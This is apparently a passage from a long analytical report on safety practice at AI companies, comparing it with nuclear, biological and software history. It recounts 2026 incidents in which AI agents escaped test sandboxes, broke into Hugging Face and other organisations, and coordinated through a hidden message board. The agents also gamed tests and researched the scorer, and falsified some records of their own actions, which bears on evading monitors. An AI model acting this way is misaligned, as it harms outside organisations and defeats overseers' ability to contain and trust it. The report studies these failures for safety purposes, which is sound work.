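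Even people close to the team were unsure what OpenAI had promised. The pledge could have meant 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth. If the pledge instead meant 20% of each year's compute, the team would get 300 units over the four years rather than 20. OpenAI never said publicly which it meant, so nobody could have held it to either.

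### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if stated safeguards were not in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the pause covered both development and release.

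Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic gave three practical reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a model was dangerous. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. A Rand study on protecting model weights had concluded that securing them against the most capable governments was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

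Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a similar explanation from an Anthropic executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

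An invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

If one company stops and its own risk disappears, the total falls to 7.8%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other four to more than about 2.5%. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, or if the others lost the benefit of the first one's safety research. But a pause by a leading company might instead lower the others' risk by frightening governments into acting. Anthropic's policy does not estimate either effect.

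Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model able to fit two years of past AI progress into one. If it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay until it loses that lead or can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its main competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. The policy does not require any delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. An update in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

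Critics mainly accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, one reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

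Karnofsky is right about the text, but the critics have the better case on what the promise was worth. It was already obvious in 2023 that competitors might not stop, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. The company says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the commitment before the commitment had made it pause. But the critics tend to overlook that a strict rule gives a company a strong reason to decide, when tests are ambiguous, that its model has not reached the threshold for stopping.

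Anthropic explained its rule changes at length, but other companies changed theirs more quietly. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind added a clause to its framework that allows it to justify a release by comparing the risk with that of competitors' models. If every company uses such a comparison, any company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the others to lower theirs.

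The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. None of the three offered to go first, and each wanted other leading companies to stop at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify.

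### Where the rules have made a difference

Anthropic's policy made the company do work it might otherwise have put off. To meet its own requirements, it developed more accurate classifiers for dangerous biology and chemistry, and it switched on the stricter set of protections in May 2025. Some other companies then built similar classifiers. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company also says the cost was reasonable. The episode therefore shows that a framework can lead to affordable precautions, but not what happens when a precaution is very expensive.

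Companies have also given up sales for the sake of safety. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. These decisions may partly have been good business, because a disaster could have brought bad publicity or legal trouble, but they are still strong evidence that AI companies sometimes put safety first.

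Outsiders can also see more than they could with most of the earlier technologies. The leading companies publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities, faults and test results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI particular credit for letting outsiders test its models. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the combined risk from its models. It must have outsiders review the report if it covers a very capable model and omits important information.

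The new policy is stronger on outside review than the old one. Stelling and colleagues, who scored an earlier version, found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's reviewers must keep trade secrets but can otherwise publish what they like. A further change in April lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

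In September 2026 Dario Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who sees daily work is much harder to mislead than one who gets a finished model for a few days. The effect will depend on who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

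### What the law now requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the law does not specify when a company must stop developing or releasing a model.

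The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the company's own framework. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 16 minutes. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably matter more than the fine. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law holds companies to what they write in their frameworks, it also gives them a reason to write less, or to replace "will" with "may".

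New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is broadly similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up a state office to oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The Future of Life Institute groups these two laws with Illinois's SB 315 and gave its reviewers the main provisions of all three as a baseline for what companies must do.

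The European Union comes closest to requiring a company to stop. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and not to go ahead if it isn't. Each developer proposes its own test of what is acceptable, but must send its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the limit would be $900 million, enough to affect a decision about a release.

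The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Those are sensible subjects, because Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of twelve frameworks did not provide for any internal audit and only two gave a board committee a clear role. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it will not face a penalty in court. By contrast, an insurer and a regulator back the American nuclear operators' private inspections.

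### The second of the four questions

Safety staff at AI companies mostly have only advisory power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and a board committee can reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive must both approve important decisions, which gives the officer more authority than Sandia's engineers ever had over a nuclear weapon. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks from its competitors, the board and the trust must also agree.

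No safety officer or committee at an AI company is publicly known to have blocked a release that the chief executive wanted. Perhaps executives listened to safety concerns before a block was needed, as they may have done with Mythos, or perhaps nobody tried to block a release. The clearest use of outside authority came after Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The department relied on its powers over exports, not on any of the new safety laws.

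## Security at AI companies and the incidents of 2026

A company's rules about releasing a model are of little use if somebody steals the model, or if it breaks into other people's computers during testing. AI companies have good commercial reasons to prevent theft. They paid less attention to what their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser) might do to outsiders, and in 2026 some of those agents attacked other organisations.

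Nobody intended these attacks, so they count as failures of safety rather than security. But the defences that failed were ordinary security measures such as passwords, network controls and alarms, so it makes sense to consider safety and security together.

### What the companies have to protect

Thieves may want a company's model weights, its research secrets or its customers' data. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A secret such as a cheaper training method could help a rival build its own model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that hackers could take any of the three. The prospectus lists foreign governments, employees under outside pressure and people who get jobs at Anthropic under false identities as threats.

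Weights are easier to guard than ideas because the files are large. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and the company lets no more than 100 kilobytes a second leave the network that holds them. A thief would need about 116 days to copy all the weights, but less than a second to copy a page describing a new training method.

The companies also have to protect outside systems that their agents can reach. They have less reason to do this well, because much of the harm falls on others.

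### Rand's five levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the Rand study that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause commitment. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
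|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading government hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same governments on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

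The stricter security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers without government backing. This was close to SL3, except that Anthropic had recently narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by some insiders. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, but these were targets for future models, not descriptions of existing defences.

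Outsiders can't easily check any of this because most companies publish little about how they protect weights, as Wang and colleagues found. Anthropic's prospectus is more informative. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company delayed the start of training on a new model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It evidently thought its existing security was not good enough for that model.

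### Thefts and leaks before the summer of 2026

The first well-known leak of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. LLaMA was much weaker than current models and the leak did no known serious harm, but Meta had no way to get the weights back.

Early in 2023 an intruder entered an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and copied details of employees' conversations about new technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual and had taken no customer data. *The New York Times* revealed the intrusion fifteen months later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at the company, had meanwhile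 warned the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and said the warning was not the reason.

In 2022 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly involved with Chinese technology firms. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Carelessness has also exposed customers' data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations.

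### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing such work, because the safeguards would have hidden their real ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, test environments closed off from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

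OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists three occasions on which its staff noticed something:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking the same hacking test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
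- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the internal service that supplied them with software, staff found that they had gained administrator control of it. The staff took the service offline, withdrew a login that all the agents had shared, and told the software's maker about the flaw.

Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of its software. Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, and the agents also used login details that some of its users had accidentally made public.

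Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an AI agent, though it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. By 19 July agents were also attacking OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets such as access keys. An alert that day led staff to discover the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July and the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

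### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

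The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they wrote in their reasoning that they expected the automatic scorer to disqualify any agent that cheated, so they looked for information about how it worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

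(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour during training, when agents got credit for results that they had reached by probing systems they should have left alone. Removing impossible tasks would have been a useful precaution, but it is often hard to tell beforehand whether a software flaw can be exploited.

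METR's account is valuable but has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says that any other removals important to the conclusions were disclosed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings or whether the company's planned remedies would work.

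### Was it neglect?

Several ordinary precautions were missing. The agents shared one login, although each could have had its own. The people on call had no clear rule for stopping a test. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly when staff used agents to write code, and much less in research tests. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

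There is a reasonable defence. The staff fixed the flaw they found in July, and nobody knew about the one the agents used next. The leaders in charge of incident response either had not heard about the message board or did not understand what it meant. The alerts must also have looked less important in May and June than they do now.

But by 5 July the staff knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal system. The American air force's panel had explained in 1972 why repairing one known flaw does not make a system secure. A test that removes a model's safeguards also needs stronger containment, just as live anthrax needs a better laboratory than a harmless strain. Stopping one test for a few weeks would have done OpenAI very little harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several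 warnings, which seems fair for the first week of July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

### Anthropic's tests and a second escape at OpenAI

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three similar incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. As in OpenAI's case, the models were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment belonging to another company. This testing partner had left internet access on, despite instructions to switch it off.

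Someone could have discovered this in a minute by trying to open a web page from inside the environment. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times, which suggests that nobody was watching them closely. In one, a model given an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system, changed settings and reached somebody's personal data. Anadolu Agency reported that another model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, and that the affected tests went back to April. The earliest test therefore took place at least three months before disclosure.

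eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic as calling the incidents "a failure of operational security". The company also blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That is a more worrying admission, because a closed network connection hides such a tendency without removing it. In a later assessment Anthropic said that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that gives models a task with no permitted solution and a badly configured environment.

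In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model had not escaped, and the institute found no resulting harm.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after it had begun to strengthen its defences. An agent in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this incident itself and disclosed it within about five days. A wider review of past activity found many more cases. By late October the company had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these cases may have been trivial, but the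 number makes it hard to treat the attack on Hugging Face as an isolated incident.

### What the companies gave up

Anthropic made its largest known transfer of staff before any of the disclosures. Starting in early April, it moved about 150 product engineers, roughly 3% of the staff it had by the end of September, to security, reliability and privacy. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying this work took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. Anthropic had just decided not to release Mythos to the public, so it was probably reacting to what the model could do.

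After the incidents, Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused training in some environments while it installed live monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company had earlier argued that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards.

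OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked away their weights. In August it paused part of its training of newer models for two weeks and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again for 11 days. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

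In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is better evidence of seriousness than the pauses, since the company gave up a nearly finished product.

The total cost is hard to estimate. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $1 billion a month on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The delay described in its prospectus probably wasted far less than that each month, because engineers could use the chips for other experiments and almost certainly did not leave them all idle. The lost time may have mattered more. Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

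### What had changed by December

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, with no access to the live internet. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, and OpenAI reported it so that others could fix it.

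The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not confirmed this.

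The rules for stopping work have improved. Under the new system, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. On 27 June, the default was to let the test continue unless the people on call had a reason to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a system that automatically ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape, and has cut off most outgoing internet traffic. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic had restarted its own hacking tests by the end of August, brought in new rules for outside testers and planned an independent review by METR.

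OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, so OpenAI seems to have skipped the shelved version. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced that version, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. That is a small sacrifice, though OpenAI could not have known in September how long the wait would be.

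### Only after accidents, or before severe harm?

Critics can say that the companies acted only after accidents. OpenAI left the hacking test running after one warning and restarted it two days after another. It made large changes after its agents had embarrassed it in public, but its first repairs did not prevent the September escape. Anthropic did not stop its outside tests until its models had entered three organisations' systems. Microsoft similarly halted work on Windows in 2002 after worms had hit its customers.

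The companies' defenders can answer that nobody is known to have died or suffered lasting damage, and that two of the world's fastest-growing companies still stopped valuable work while under pressure from competitors. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases did as much in response to so little harm. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 did better, because they stopped before any accident, but they had much less money at stake.

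The April transfer of engineers and the delay intended to protect weights are the best evidence against the claim that these companies act only after accidents, but both have a commercial explanation. The weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, so protecting them from theft would make sense even if the company cared nothing for outsiders. The escapes are a better test of how a company handles risks to other people, and in those cases the important precautions came late. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company has since become more careful, but the decision followed a summer of bad publicity and government attention.

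The events fit Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of a new technology fairly well, since the first serious accidents were small enough to learn from. But if a more capable future model altered the records of its own actions, its developers might not notice an accident and so could not learn from it. METR found that the agents had researched how to do this, and about 7% of the transcripts it checked contained small falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it found changed the logs that its monitors see.

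### The third and fourth questions

Work on protecting weights began reasonably early. Anthropic's first framework included security requirements in 2023, and Rand's levels gave companies specific targets the next year, before models were as useful to attackers as they are now. Companies started work on containing agents late, given what was already known. OpenAI had published research on models that exploit faulty rewards a decade earlier, and engineers have known for much longer that programs should have no more access than they need. As in the rest of the software industry, the companies had most of the knowledge before the accidents but did not apply it everywhere.

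The results are difficult to judge. No theft of a leading American company's most capable weights is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place. OpenAI also kept its 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year, so other companies may have unreported ones. Containment failed in the summer of 2026. In the autumn, OpenAI's own agents and outside reviewers found flaws that the company could repair before they did any known harm. That is more encouraging, but it also shows how many weaknesses remained in systems that OpenAI had already begun to rebuild.

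## What the cases share, where they differ and why

OpenAI's staff had warnings before their agents attacked Hugging Face, much as the company that built the Three Mile Island reactor had a warning memo before the reactor's core melted. The table gives short answers to the four questions for each case.

| Technology | Resources | Authority | When work began | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
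| Nuclear weapons | Large for wartime secrecy, uneven for safety | Safety engineers could only warn | Before the first test, but known fixes waited years | No accidental nuclear yield; the Soviet Union got the design |
| Civil nuclear power | Too few regulators in the 1960s, very large later | American experts could only advise until 1975; the regulator could then close plants | Before the first commercial reactor, but specific warnings went unheeded | Few deaths for the power produced; three famous accidents |
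| Recombinant DNA | Mostly containment and delay | Strong over federally funded biologists, none over companies | Before any harm | Research went on while scientists found the danger was small |
| Pathogens and made-to-order DNA | Generous for containment, little for studying mistakes | Split among agencies; voluntary for DNA companies | In laboratories, after repeated mistakes; in DNA synthesis, before any known attack | Deaths at Sverdlovsk; DNA screening with large gaps |
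| Software and the internet | Little before 2002 | Very little before Microsoft's release reviews | Research by 1970, common practice 30 years later | Large gains once companies removed whole types of flaw |
| Nanotechnology | 1–5% of federal research money in 2006 | The safety group could not direct spending | Before any confirmed illness, after products went on sale | Early discovery of a dangerous type of nanotube |
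| AI companies | Growing fast, below 10% on most counts | Mostly advisory | Early for model weights, late for agents | No known theft of the leading American companies' best weights; agents attacked outsiders |

### Patterns and exceptions

In most cases the longest delay came after someone found the danger. Sandia's engineers waited about 16 years for the government to deal with the older bombs. Babcock & Wilcox had 13 months to act on Bert Dunn's memo, and TEPCO had almost three years to act on its tsunami calculation. But the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere got an answer quickly, the biologists of 1974 stopped within a year of seeing the problem, and the air force had its first coded locks seven months after the funding arrived.

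The people responsible for safety could usually advise but not stop the work. The main exceptions were the NIH, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Microsoft's central security team. Bodies with the authority to stop work did not always use it. The Commission, for example, let the owner of Davis-Besse put off an inspection.

Organisations also tended to protect their own property better than they protected outsiders. The Manhattan Project guarded its secrets closely but did not warn the people living near the Trinity test. Anthropic delayed a training run for more than a month to protect its weights, but nobody checked whether its partner's test environment was connected to the internet. DNA companies are an exception, because they began screening orders even though most of the possible harm would have fallen on other people. Louis Slotin's death does not fit the pattern either, because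 he was the person in most danger.

The neglected precautions often required little money or effort: a letter to power companies, a few salaries at OpenSSL, a separate login for each agent. This is partly because the earlier sections identified neglect by a specific warning and an affordable remedy, so neglect was clearest where the remedy was easy. If a project wrongly rejected a very expensive precaution, the evidence would usually be ambiguous, as it is for the navy's choice of explosive for the Trident II.

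### Competition

The most common explanation for neglect at AI companies is that they are racing one another. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

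Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The next team will therefore not try to overtake as long as

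s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, its safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Information can also make it more dangerous. The table is calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

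| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have much chance of winning, and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability have neither reason to take risks. However, if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a strong and careful winner more likely.

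The Manhattan Project was the most desperate race among the cases, yet its physicists checked whether a bomb could ignite the air. Arthur Compton reportedly thought Nazi slavery would be better than the end of mankind, which corresponds to an enmity below 1 in the model. The calculation also delayed the project very little, whereas the model assumes that every precaution slows a team down.

Neglect also occurred where there was no race. Slotin died after the war had ended, and the CDC had no competitor when it sent out live anthrax. The biologists competed fiercely for scientific credit but still paused together. So competition is neither necessary nor sufficient for neglect. It best explains neglect in 1990s software and in AI, where Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as a main reason for dropping its pause commitment. The money at stake is also much larger in AI than in the other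 cases. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend over $7 trillion on expanding AI in five years, and they will need profits to justify that spending.

### Two models of the current race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule instead sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

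The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the prize for winning so that they would choose to. The model shows what could make companies race that fast, but it can't show that they race.

At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. A company that only wanted its profits sooner would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Because it bears only a third of the danger it adds, and its two rivals bear the rest, it would require three times that reduction, or 0.0075. This is still far below 0.083, so impatience and shared danger explain only part of the speed, and the prize must explain the rest.

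Removing the prize before the shared danger closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When the results from both orders are averaged, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of prize would make companies choose the assumed research share.

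Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The White House Accord does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Even if every racing company gave a quarter of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's analysis would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. But if they all published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the teams in their model learn how far ahead their rivals are but not how to catch up.

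Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where a single regulated company should find more compute for safety. The company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If customers give up about two months' worth of services over the takeoff period and the company spends more of the extra safety compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous version.

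Whether safety compute should come from customers depends on how much of the compute they would get once capability research is finished. If they would get more than 63.5%, it is better to take the safety compute from customers, because slowing the research would delay a large benefit to them. If they would get less, capability research should contribute too. A company that already uses very little of its compute for customers should also take the safety compute from research. Gan cites the accounts of one company that spends at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than customers, which matches the figures in Anthropic's prospectus.

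Both models assume that half of normal progress on safety comes with time and needs no compute of its own. This makes slowing down look more effective and extra safety compute less effective. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and leaves losses to the public out of the common rule's goal. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The result that one company's restraint achieves less than a common rule is more believable, because it depends mainly on rivals not slowing down by the same amount.

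Competition law may make a common rule harder to agree on. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter AI companies from testing one another's models or sharing accident reports. He suggests that the American government issue guidance on such cooperation or give it legal protection. A joint pause is legally riskier, because agreements between competitors to restrict output are a central concern of antitrust law. The nuclear operators who shared their inspection grades after 1979 could cooperate more easily because most of them did not compete for customers.

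### Complex systems and careful organisations

Competition cannot explain failures in organisations that had no rivals. Some researchers blame the technology itself. Perrow (1999) argues in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however hard people try to prevent them. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that operators cannot see or understand in time, and tight coupling lets trouble spread before anyone can stop it.

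Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and others who do dangerous work with few disasters, and concluded that good design and management can prevent most accidents. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety*, and Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces his comparison. Its main points are:

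| | High reliability | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|
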